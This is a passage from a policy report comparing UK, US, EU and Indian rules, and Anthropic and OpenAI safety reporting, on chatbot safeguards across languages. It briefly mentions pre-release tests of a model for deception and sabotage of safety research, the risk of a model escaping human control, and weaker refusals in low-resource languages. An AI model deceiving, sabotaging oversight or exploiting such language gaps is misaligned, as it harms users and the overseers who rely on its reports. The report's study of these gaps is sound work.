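Even when the Act applies, the clause on languages fits chatbots poorly. Ofcom's code for search services contains the same clause, which applies to large general search engines and services with several kinds of risk. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore have to consider its users' languages. But the clause is about "search moderation", which means reviewing search content and removing illegal pages from the results or moving them lower. Such moderation would help if the chatbot found a Polish website that promotes suicide, but it has little to do with an answer the model writes itself, where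 the user depends on refusal training and crisis messages that work in Polish.

The same gap limited Ofcom earlier in 2026, when it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, X's chatbot, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, gave the government the power to bring more chatbots under the rules. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use this power, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

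Providers of the newly covered services would have to assess and reduce the risk that their product generates illegal content. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation also includes questions about image, video and audio generators and about tools that act on a user's behalf.

The government objects that "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections in place", and the minister responsible wants families to have the same protection everywhere. One could make the same argument about a single chatbot that poses different risks in English and Polish, but the announcement doesn't mention language. The consultation is a good opportunity to raise the point, since it covers what the new services should have to do. The simplest addition would be to require risk assessments to cover each language that many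 UK users write in, which would extend to chatbots roughly the standard the codes already set for social networks.

The planned duties concern illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, so they would still miss some of the harms that tests have found in neglected languages. For example, a chatbot that wrongly agrees in Burmese that a drug is safe to take every day may injure someone without producing anything illegal.

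### The LISTOS bill

In the US, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and three other Democrats introduced the *Language-Inclusive Support and Transparency for Online Services Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or LISTOS Act, on 17 December 2025. It would apply to websites and apps that let people share, view or search for content and have at least 10 million monthly users in the US.

The bill's central provision requires that a platform's processes for finding and removing illegal or rule-breaking content be "reasonably consistent for languages in which the covered platform engages in monetization practices". A company that makes money from Vietnamese speakers, for example, would have to moderate Vietnamese about as carefully as English. The bill defines monetisation as "any avenues" through which a platform might earn revenue, such as selling advertisements.

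This rule requires parity in processes rather than results. Meta's processes were plainly inconsistent in May 2021, when it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. If it had added an equally elaborate but very inaccurate Hebrew classifier, it could have argued that the processes now matched. The bill partly addresses this argument by requiring anyone who makes or enforces rules under the provision to consider staffing, language proficiency and "the effectiveness of automated systems". A regulator could therefore decide that two classifiers with very different error rates are not consistent, though the bill does not specify how large a difference is reasonable.

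The bill also sets no minimum standard, so a platform could make its moderation consistent by weakening it in English, as in the invented chatbot example. A separate clause makes this hard to prevent, because it bars regulators from requiring a platform to take any particular action on a specific post or class of content. The senators presumably wanted to keep the government from deciding what people may say online, but the clause also stops a regulator from requiring a platform to remove death threats in every language.

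Two exceptions narrow the duty further. It does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which the platform can't read, or to a language that fewer than 100,000 of the service's users in the US use for most of the year. For example, a platform that sells advertising in Amharic and has 10 million Amharic-speaking users in Ethiopia but 60,000 in the US would not have to meet any standard for moderating Amharic under this provision. The bill would do most for large immigrant communities, particularly Spanish speakers, and least for people in the kind of crisis that first drew attention to the problem.

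The bill's rule about reporting tools has fewer limits. A platform would have to make these tools accessible in every language in which it offers its service, with no minimum number of users, and the rule isn't explicitly restricted to the US. Read literally, it would have required Facebook to give its Burmese users a reporting form in Burmese once it had introduced a Burmese interface. Before then, Facebook could have replied that it didn't offer its service in Burmese, even though millions of people were posting in the language. A better rule would depend on which languages people use on a platform.

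### What American platforms would have to publish

The LISTOS bill would also require yearly public reports, which in some respects would be more informative than those under the DSA.

| Subject | What platforms would report |
|---|---|
| Moderators | Numbers by country, region and language, with their level of proficiency |
| Training and support | Any differences between languages, regions, or employees and contractors |
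| Automated tools | What the platform monitors to keep them consistent across languages, and which languages it monitors |
| Revenue | The share that comes from each language |
| Translation | The share of posts that moderators read in the original language rather than in machine translation |
| Removals | Number of posts removed in each language |
| User reports | Average response time in each language |

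The revenue figures would be new and probably unwelcome to the companies. If Spanish brought in 15% of a platform's American revenue but only 3% of its moderators worked in Spanish, the company would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford more. The translation figures would also matter, because a platform can claim to moderate a language when its staff see only a machine translation, which may be as misleading as Facebook's Burmese translations were in 2018.

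But the bill doesn't clearly require platforms to report error rates. A platform would have to give information on the "performance metrics" it monitors, which could mean the results or only the names of the measures. The number of removals is a poor substitute because it can rise when moderation improves, when users post more abuse or when a classifier wrongly removes more harmless posts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would write the detailed rules, could also request recall by language, as the EU does. The reports could then show whether moderation was consistent across languages.

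The bill deals with large language models mainly through nonbinding advice. The FTC would set up a group of officials, community representatives, and current or former moderators and platform employees to recommend best practices for technology that may perform differently depending on the language. The bill's definition of this technology expressly includes large language models.

Some chatbots might still fall under the binding provisions. They cover search engines, and a chatbot that searches the web arguably lets people "search for and access" other people's content. If such a chatbot has 10 million American users and earns money from subscriptions in Spanish, its filters might have to work about as well in Spanish as in English. That would be a significant duty, but it depends on a generous reading of a definition that the senators seem to have written for social networks. The requirement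 also refers to detecting and removing content, so a chatbot company could argue that it doesn't cover training a model to refuse.

### Why the bill has not become law

The bill's sponsors argue that companies leave up harmful posts in other languages that they would remove in English. In *Wyden, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Increase Multilingual Content Moderation Enforcement and Transparency*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, Wyden mentions scams in Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese and argues that every community deserves "the same protections from Big Tech as their English-speaking neighbors".

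The evidence for Spanish is mixed. X had far fewer moderators per post in Spanish than in English, which supports the sponsors' claim, but Global Witness's small advertising tests in the US showed no clear disadvantage for Spanish. The reports the bill would require would provide better evidence, a good reason to pass the reporting requirement even if one doubts the claim.

In 2023, Luján and four other senators introduced an earlier version of the bill, which they said would also improve multilingual large language models, according to the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján Introduces Legislation to Increase Multilingual Content Moderation Enforcement and Transparency*. LegiScan's *Language-Inclusive Support and Transparency for Online Services Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee. LegiScan also lists no action on the House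 version, which had eight Democratic sponsors, after its referral to a subcommittee. The 2025 bill went to the same Senate committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Language-Inclusive Support and Transparency for Online Services Act of 2025* (2025) showed no later action in September 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Every listed sponsor has been a Democrat, which has probably hurt the legislation's chances in the Senate since Republicans took control in 2025. But the 2023 bill stalled there under a Democratic majority, so party control does not fully explain the lack of progress.

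If a later Congress passed the bill, the FTC would enforce it. State attorneys general could also sue over inconsistent moderation or inaccessible reporting tools and seek damages for their residents, but they could not sue over missing reports. Individual users would have no right to sue under the bill. The bill also leaves Section 230 unchanged, the law under which the Rohingya plaintiffs lost, so a platform sued by a state would probably argue that Section 230 protects its moderation decisions. A court would then have to decide how the two laws fit together, because the bill does not say which one prevails.

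### Machine translation in American health care

The US has a binding rule on the safety of some automated language tools, but it applies to health care providers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under its regulations, a hospital or clinic "must take reasonable steps to provide meaningful access" to each person with limited English. This provision, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, was still on the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal rules, in July 2026.

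According to the copy on CustomsMobile, the same regulation requires a "qualified human translator" to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions that give the dose of a heart medicine would meet all three conditions, while a parking notice would probably meet none.

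The review requirement applies regardless of how well machines translate a given language. A hospital must have the dose checked in Spanish, which machines translate very well, and in Amharic, which they have had much less text to learn from. Because the rule sets a minimum standard for how a provider checks a text, it protects speakers of small languages without anyone having to measure a gap in translation quality. The drawback is that a qualified Amharic translator may be hard to find at night.

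The rule is less clear about when the review must happen. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires a translator to check critical machine translations "as soon as practicable". In an emergency, a patient could presumably receive a faulty translation before anyone checks it. The guidance is stricter about who counts as qualified, and employees do not qualify just by describing themselves as fluent. Platforms that count moderators under the DSA face no comparable test. HHS also states that language assistance must be free, accurate and timely.

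Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website and patients ask it about their medicines in Spanish. If the chatbot answers in English and a second program translates the answer, a human translator would have to check it, so the patient would have to wait for a reply. If the chatbot writes directly in Spanish, the hospital could argue that the review rule doesn't apply because nothing was translated. The patient faces much the same danger in both cases. The hospital would still have to provide meaningful access, but that is far less specific than a requirement for human review.

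Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* calls the federal framework "ambiguous" and notes that states have added different rules on disclosure and review. It concludes that AI can assist with translation but cannot in practice replace a qualified person where the law requires meaningful access. That reading is sensible for documents, but it would be better for HHS to state explicitly whether it also applies to chatbots that answer directly in the patient's language.

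In US health law, both Section 1557 and HHS's rules under the Civil Rights Act prohibit unintentional discrimination against people with limited English, according to the National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy organisation. Prohibited acts include giving someone a service that is "different or provided differently than provided to others". If a hospital's chatbot recognised emergencies much less often in Spanish than in English, a patient would not have to show that the hospital intended this. In the Kenyan case against Meta, by contrast, the plaintiffs may have to prove that the bias was intentional.

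All these duties fall on the organisation that provides the care. The rule does not protect someone at home who asks ChatGPT about a dose in Spanish, because OpenAI does not become a health care provider by answering the question. A hospital could demand test results for each language before it buys a chatbot, and would have good reason to, since it would be responsible for the chatbot's failures.

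### The rules compared

| Rule | Product covered | Kind of duty | Status and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code for social networks | Large or multi-risk services where users share content, including chatbots that are part of them | Staff and tools, with regard to UK users' languages | In force; Ofcom can issue fines, but no language case is publicly known |
| UK code for search services | Large general or multi-risk search services, including chatbots that qualify | Staff and tools, with regard to UK users' languages | Ofcom can issue fines, but no language case is publicly known |
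| UK plan for other chatbots | Standalone chatbots and possibly other AI tools | Risk assessment; no language duty announced | Consultation open until 26 January 2027 |
| LISTOS bill, moderation | Platforms with 10 million US users; possibly chatbots that search the web | Parity of processes in languages that earn money | Not passed; the FTC and states would enforce it |
| LISTOS bill, reports | The same | Disclosure by language | Not passed; the FTC would enforce it |
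| LISTOS bill, reporting tools | The same | Tools in every language of the service | Not passed; the FTC and states would enforce it |
| US health care regulation | Machine translation used by federally funded health care providers | Human review of critical texts | In force; HHS assesses compliance |

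## Voluntary commitments and company reporting, 2023 to 2026

Hardly any of the rules described so far require a company to test a chatbot's safeguards in more than one language, so protection in other languages depends largely on what companies do voluntarily. The most general standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which Facebook cited in defence of its country tiers. Facebook described the principles as ranking harms by scale, severity and the chance of a remedy. A company that followed them would put more work into Amharic during a war in Ethiopia than into Danish in peacetime. It couldn't justify weak safeguards in Amharic by citing low advertising revenue from Ethiopians, because revenue isn't one of the criteria. The principles therefore support protection in proportion to danger rather than equal protection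 in every language.

In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, deal mainly with severe risks from the most advanced models. Bhatia and colleagues describe a promise made in New Delhi in 2026 to test in several languages as a "first of its kind", which suggests that neither earlier set included one. A company that has promised to report its models' limitations should arguably mention safeguards that fail in Swahili, but it won't know about them unless it tests in Swahili.

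Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the summit series behind the New Delhi promise began in 2023 with the existential risks of advanced AI and had turned to adoption and development by 2026. This shift helps explain why languages got onto the agenda, and perhaps also why the companies' promises about languages contain little about safety.

### The New Delhi commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Under the first of the two voluntary commitments, companies will share anonymised information on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. The second is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

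IANS's news agency report *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) gives the fullest account of the second commitment. Companies will work with governments and local organisations on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation" for languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions.) They keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". IANS's wording is probably close to the official text, because its description of the first commitment matches the ministry's wording as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

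TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The minister called 12 people to the stage, so there may have been more signatories, or some companies may have sent two people. The list includes no Chinese developer, and it also omits Mistral, whose Large 3 had the widest gap between high-resource and low-resource languages of any large model in the MultiJail test.

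According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw introduced "two significant commitments" but numbered four, because he restated the second one twice. He gave no deadline, no number of languages and no way to check whether a company had met the commitments.

### Whether the pledge covers safety

The reported wording is about how well AI works. IANS described the aim as "the effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", and Vaishnaw spoke of AI that "works effectively across languages and across countries". Neither mentioned harm, refusals or safeguards in connection with languages, but Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put both commitments under the heading "A pair of safety commitments".

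One can read the wording as covering safety. If a chatbot's safeguards fail in Hindi, it doesn't work effectively in Hindi, and anyone who evaluates a health chatbot in its real context has to consider whether it gives dangerous advice. Government testers already treat multilingual evaluation as a safety matter. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by public institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, has separate parts on how well safeguards work and on the quality of refusals.

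But a company could also keep the promise without ever sending its model a harmful request, for example by helping to build a benchmark on Indian history or Tamil grammar. ThePrint reports that in April Sarvam launched a test of speech recognition in Indian languages, arguing that the standard measures can distort how such systems are judged. Such a test has some value for safety, since a voice assistant can't respond well to a suicidal user it mishears, but it doesn't measure the response. The reported text better fits the narrower reading, in which safety tests are one way to keep the promise but not required.

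It isn't clear that the pledge requires each company to test its own models. Bhatia and colleagues read it as a "clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" that developers conduct multilingual evaluations. But in the wording reported by IANS, companies promise only material that will "support" evaluation. Under that wording, a company that paid for a Hausa dataset and never tested its chatbot on it could claim to have kept the pledge.

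The two commitments also differ on publication. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, reports that companies pledged to publish statistics on how people use AI, but describes no such pledge for language test results. Under the reported terms, Google could find that its model gives more dangerous answers in Bengali than in English without disclosing it. Any results it did publish might not be comparable with OpenAI's, since each company can choose its own method.

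### What critics want added

Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society organisations and research centres in the United States, Europe and India, call the pledge "a massive step forward" but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want people outside the companies to run some of the tests. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk legal threats, so Bhatia and colleagues ask companies to protect good-faith research, as many do for research into security flaws. Some companies give selected researchers special access, but this lets the companies choose who tests their models.

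Bhatia and colleagues want companies to regularly publish detailed results from the tests they run themselves, and to tell the affected communities what has improved. A company might object that such details would show attackers which languages to use. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact prompts, and perhaps for delaying results on weapons until the company has fixed the weakness. The argument is weak for results on self-harm or medical advice, where a bad answer hurts the person who asked.

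Even a willing company may lack good tests. Bhatia and colleagues cite Microsoft research which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They also want tests to fit how a product is used. If a chatbot gives advice on reproductive health in Tagalog, for instance, the test should cover the barriers that women in the Philippines face as well as whether the model understands Tagalog. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this approach in India with a set of tests called Samiksha. Community health workers told them which terms people use and what length of answer people prefer. The same workers would probably know how people in their area hint at suicide, which a translator working from English prompts could not be expected to know.

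Chair (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, is more sceptical about the new interest in languages, describing a "rush for linguistic diversity" by companies that want new markets. Chair argues that without safeguards and governance, this rush creates political and social risks and sidelines people who have worked on their own languages for years. Chair recalls that before the pandemic, people in Africa who raised the subject were "laughed out of rooms" because others thought the continent's real problem was internet access.

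A commercial motive can be compatible with safety, since a company has reason to avoid harming people it hopes to sell to. The order of the work matters more. If companies improve their models' Oromo before they work on safeguards in that language, an evaluation that measures only effectiveness would show progress, even though the models would have lost the accidental protection that the AfriGuard tests found.

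### Anthropic's combined figures

Developers publish each major model with a system card or model card, a report that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. The New Delhi signatories could use these cards to show what they have done about languages.

The number of languages Anthropic covers in its safety tests has varied. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* states that the company ran a shortened set of single-request tests on Claude Opus 4.1, in English only. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covered seven languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of that card, reports that the model handled 97.84% of harmful requests safely overall, with "minimal differences" between the languages.

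Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers the same seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests fall into 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Anthropic tested the model both through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model, and with the instructions it gives the model on its own website, claude.ai, some of which concern safety. The table gives unsafe response rates, converted from the card's rates of harmless answers.

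| Single-message test, seven languages combined | API, no added instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all areas: unsafe response rate | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests, all areas: refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Harmful requests about child safety: unsafe response rate | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Messages suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm: unsafe response rate | 0.70% | 0% |

These rates are low, and Anthropic graded strictly. Many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Unlike many developers, it also reports both unsafe answers and over-refusal. However, the table doesn't give a separate figure for each language.

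A combined rate can hide a large gap between languages. If each of the seven languages accounts for a seventh of the requests, their unsafe response rates on claude.ai must add up to 7 × 0.47%, or 3.29%. Six languages at 0.2% would then leave the seventh at about 2.1%, ten times as high. Through the API the rates add up to 37.3%, so six languages at 4% would leave the seventh at 13.3%. A language with a smaller share of the requests could have an even higher rate without changing the combined rate. Nothing in the card suggests that Fable 5.1 has such a gap, and the "minimal differences" in April make a very large one unlikely, but a reader can't rule one out.

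The result for suicide and self-harm on claude.ai is more informative because the combined rate is zero, which means the model gave no harmful answer to these messages in any of the seven languages. But this result covers only single messages. In longer simulated conversations on the same subject, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and 94% of the time on claude.ai, with margins of error of 14 and 7 points. The table for those conversations doesn't list any languages. Separate figures for each language would be most useful here, because Marx and Dunaiski found in their retest that safeguards in low-resource languages were weaker in long conversations than against single requests.

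Anthropic could probably publish the seven rates without running another test. The margin of error on the claude.ai figure is 0.08 points. If this is the usual 95% margin and the answers are independent, the number of answers is roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.0047 × 0.9953 ÷ 0.0008² ≈ 28,000

or about 4,000 per language if Anthropic divided them evenly. As calculated earlier, about 1,140 prompts per language are enough to tell an unsafe response rate of 4% from one of 2%. The real number of different prompts may be much smaller, since developers often send the same prompt several times, but Anthropic knows that number too.

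Anthropic tests knowledge in far more languages than it tests refusals. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a set of general knowledge questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on questions about Indian culture and other subjects in ten Indian languages and English. These tests fit the New Delhi pledge well, but they don't show whether the model will refuse a dangerous request in Yoruba. The averages can also hide a low score in one language. If the model scored 95% in 41 of the 42 languages, it could score 53% in the remaining one and still average 94%. The company acknowledges in the card that the quality of the model's answers varies by language, but the two averages don't show by how much.

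### OpenAI's tests by type of harm

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, groups its results for harmful requests, jailbreaks and mental health by type of harm or attack, and reports separate tests for users under 18. It doesn't break any of these results down by language. OpenAI's main safety tests used difficult examples taken from or modelled on real conversations with its products. People write to ChatGPT in many languages, so the examples may well include several, but a reader can't tell which ones or how many.

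OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all of these tests. Astra could still be worse for some users. If 5% of the examples were in low-resource languages, and Astra scored ten points lower on those and two points higher on the rest, its overall score would still rise by 1.4 points.

The table compares the four cards on tests of harmful requests.

| Model | Languages named | What a reader learns about gaps |
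|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | English only | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 7 | Differences were "minimal", according to a summary |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 7 | One combined rate |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None in the main safety results | Nothing from those results |

Both September cards appeared more than six months after Anthropic and OpenAI signed the New Delhi pledge. Anthropic's main test of harmful requests covered the same seven languages as in April. OpenAI had already been doing the kind of work the pledge describes. ThePrint reports that in 2025 the company introduced a framework for testing AI on Indian culture and language. Neither company has broken the pledge, which doesn't specify a number of languages or clearly require safety results.

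Two companies' cards don't represent the industry. xAI, which is not among the nine signatories, lists six languages that it uses in its refusal tests. Most of the reports on multilingual models that Yong and colleagues surveyed mentioned no such work.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic and OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards that protect users, such as Anthropic's real-time monitoring and the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside its model. This makes sense if the purpose is to measure the model itself. With the safeguards in place, a Hindi speaker is probably safer than the model's own rate suggests. But independent tests of other companies' moderation classifiers have found large gaps between languages, so the safeguards may protect Hindi speakers less than English speakers.

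On claude.ai, Anthropic's instructions cut the overall unsafe response rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, but the combined figures don't show whether they helped equally in all seven languages. Businesses that build on the API have to write their own instructions. A clinic in Lagos using Fable 5.1 for a Yoruba health chatbot would find Yoruba in Anthropic's list of knowledge tests but no published refusal rate for it, so the clinic would have to run its own test.

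The quality of the tests is just as hard to judge from the results. To rule out bad translations and weak automated judges, a reader would need to know who wrote the Hindi prompts and how often the judge agreed with Hindi speakers. Anthropic does not report either with its combined rates.

Outside testers could answer some of these questions, and companies already work with them on other subjects. Before OpenAI released Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack outside software projects or sabotage safety research. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had three days to test it for deception. The institute also took part in the multilingual exercise mentioned above, so OpenAI could ask it to test the next model across languages before release and publish the rates for each language.

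## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, from August 2026

OpenAI published its main safety results for GPT-6 Astra without breaking them down by language. It will soon have to consider language more carefully, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) under the DSA on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaching these duties.

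ChatGPT's search function is far above the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) gives a figure of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. Search Engine Journal reported about 159.1 million for the six months to the end of March 2026, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed, in comments reported by PYMNTS, that all three figures leave out people who use ChatGPT only for purposes other than search.

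### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites", or all those in a particular language, and may return the results in any format. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The AI Act supports this approach, since under Recital 119 the DSA should be interpreted "in a technology-neutral manner" and an AI system can provide a search engine.

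The Commission could instead have designated ChatGPT as a platform, like Facebook. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label might have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content, because laws on platforms generally protect a company from liability for what its users upload. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

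### Language duties for search engines and platforms

The DSA's main duties on risk apply to search engines as well as platforms. OpenAI must therefore consider linguistic aspects when it assesses risks, including those to elections, minors and users' mental well-being. It must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. An independent auditor must check its compliance every year, although OpenAI selects the auditor, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

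The duty to publish figures by language applies only to very large online platforms (VLOPs), not to very large online search engines. Article 42, as reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, names both kinds of service in its paragraphs on half-yearly reports, user numbers and risk assessments, but paragraph 2, on moderators' languages and accuracy by language, names only platforms. The official reporting forms in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) also mark the rows for these figures "Only for VLOPs".

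| Duty | Very large platforms | Very large search engines, including ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks, including linguistic aspects | Yes | Yes |
| Take reasonable measures against them | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the risk assessment and audit report | Yes | Yes |
| Report monthly users in each member state | Yes | Yes |
| Report overall accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation | Yes | Yes |
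| Report these three measures for each official EU language | Yes | No |
| Report the number of moderators for each official EU language | Yes | No |

A chatbot writes its own answers in the user's language, while a search engine mostly lists pages that other people have written. Legislators may have asked search engines for less detail on languages for that reason, which doesn't apply to chatbots. The lighter rule for search engines could also create an odd difference between Grok and ChatGPT. If Grok's answers count as part of X, which is a platform, X would have to include the tools that moderate them in its figures by language, while OpenAI could publish a single figure for ChatGPT.

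Even the overall figures may reveal little about a chatbot's safety. The forms deal mainly with decisions to remove or restrict content, but when a model declines to explain how to make a poison, there is nothing to remove. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Joan Barata, an expert on freedom of expression law, said that a chatbot's content policies are more complex than a traditional platform's because some are "implemented at the technical level" rather than written as rules. OpenAI might therefore report how accurate its classifiers are but leave out its model's refusals.

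OpenAI could choose to publish more. The Commission encourages companies to break their figures down further, and the forms have a free-text field on error rates that applies to search engines too. Where possible, companies should use this field to describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. Language would be an obvious way to group users, but the instructions don't mention it here. Outsiders will be able to use the compulsory user numbers by country to estimate roughly how many people rely on ChatGPT in a small language.

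The Commission might be able to close part of the gap by also designating a feature of ChatGPT as a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that custom GPTs already meet the definition. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can share with all registered users. OpenAI would have to publish figures by language if at least 45 million people in the EU used custom GPTs each month, but the number of users isn't public. Even then, the figures would presumably cover only the moderation of custom GPTs, not ordinary conversations.

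Language also affects how people can complain. On its DSA page, OpenAI asks for communications in English and says it will translate anything else with internal tools and reply in English. This request comes directly after the instructions for public authorities, so it may not apply to ordinary users, who can contact an AI support chat or fill in a form to report illegal content. A Latvian regulator complaining about a dangerous answer in Latvian would have to translate it or trust OpenAI's tools to do so. If the danger lay in an idiom or an ambiguous phrase, the translation could easily lose it.

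### Conversations without a web search

Lawyers disagree about whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. For example, Stan, citing a report by Politico, says the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. ChatGPT could mislead the user in either case.

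The definition of a search engine supports the narrow reading because it refers to searching websites. Before the designation, Barata objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. He wanted to distinguish tools that only help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even answers based on a search.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) makes the best case for a broader reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. More importantly, Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be such a system. Even if it isn't, they expect the assessment to cover how the model's design and training affect the information people receive. Their comparison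 with Snapchat is less helpful to this case, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which suggests that part of an app can stay outside the designation.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT works like a search engine even when offline. Its training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's parameters, which the model uses to answer questions on almost any subject. They also point out that ChatGPT starts searches automatically, for 46% of prompts according to a 2025 figure they cite, and conclude that all its users should count towards the threshold. This stretches the definition of a search engine far, because a model that recalls a fact isn't searching any websites. The argument about related systems is stronger because it holds even if chatting is not a form of search.

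The two functions are hard to separate in practice. The same model can answer with or without a search, and one conversation can include both kinds of answer. If OpenAI tests how well the model refuses dangerous requests in Latvian with web search on, it will also learn a good deal about how the model behaves with search off.

A narrow reading of the DSA, covering only answers that use web search, could give speakers of different languages unequal coverage. Suppose ChatGPT searched the web for half of all English prompts but only a third of Latvian ones, perhaps because there are fewer useful pages in Latvian. Two thirds of answers to Latvian prompts would then fall outside the DSA, compared with half for English. OpenAI's user figures don't show whether there is such a difference.

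### How the DSA assessment affects the AI Act

The scope of the designation also affects OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Under *Recital 118* of that law, AI models and systems embedded in a very large search engine are subject to the DSA's rules on managing risk. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled", unless there are significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. A model's escape from human control is not a typical risk of a search engine, so OpenAI would probably still have to assess it under the AI Act. But the DSA does cover serious harm to mental well-being. If OpenAI's DSA assessment ignored how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users in Latvian, the AI Act might not require OpenAI to assess this either.

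OpenAI could argue that conversations without a web search fall outside the DSA. But if its DSA assessment left them out, the company should not also benefit from the presumption that it had dealt with their risks under the AI Act.

According to recital 32 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act keep the DSA's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit as the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is a very large search engine or part of one. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The amendments also make the Office the only authority that can enforce the Act against providers of such systems. This makes little difference for ChatGPT, which the Office would supervise anyway because OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and its underlying model.

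Another part of recital 32 could make language gaps harder to act on. Authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the AI Office obtained OpenAI's test results and found that ChatGPT was much less safe in Latvian than in English, the officials who enforce the DSA could ask for the Office's opinion. But they would need OpenAI's consent to use the results, or they would have to request them again under the DSA.

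### An assessment for suicidal users who write in Latvian

Article 34 requires OpenAI to consider language but doesn't specify how. ChatGPT's replies to people in a suicidal crisis who write in Latvian are a useful example, because Latvian is one of the smaller official EU languages and a bad reply can lead to a death.

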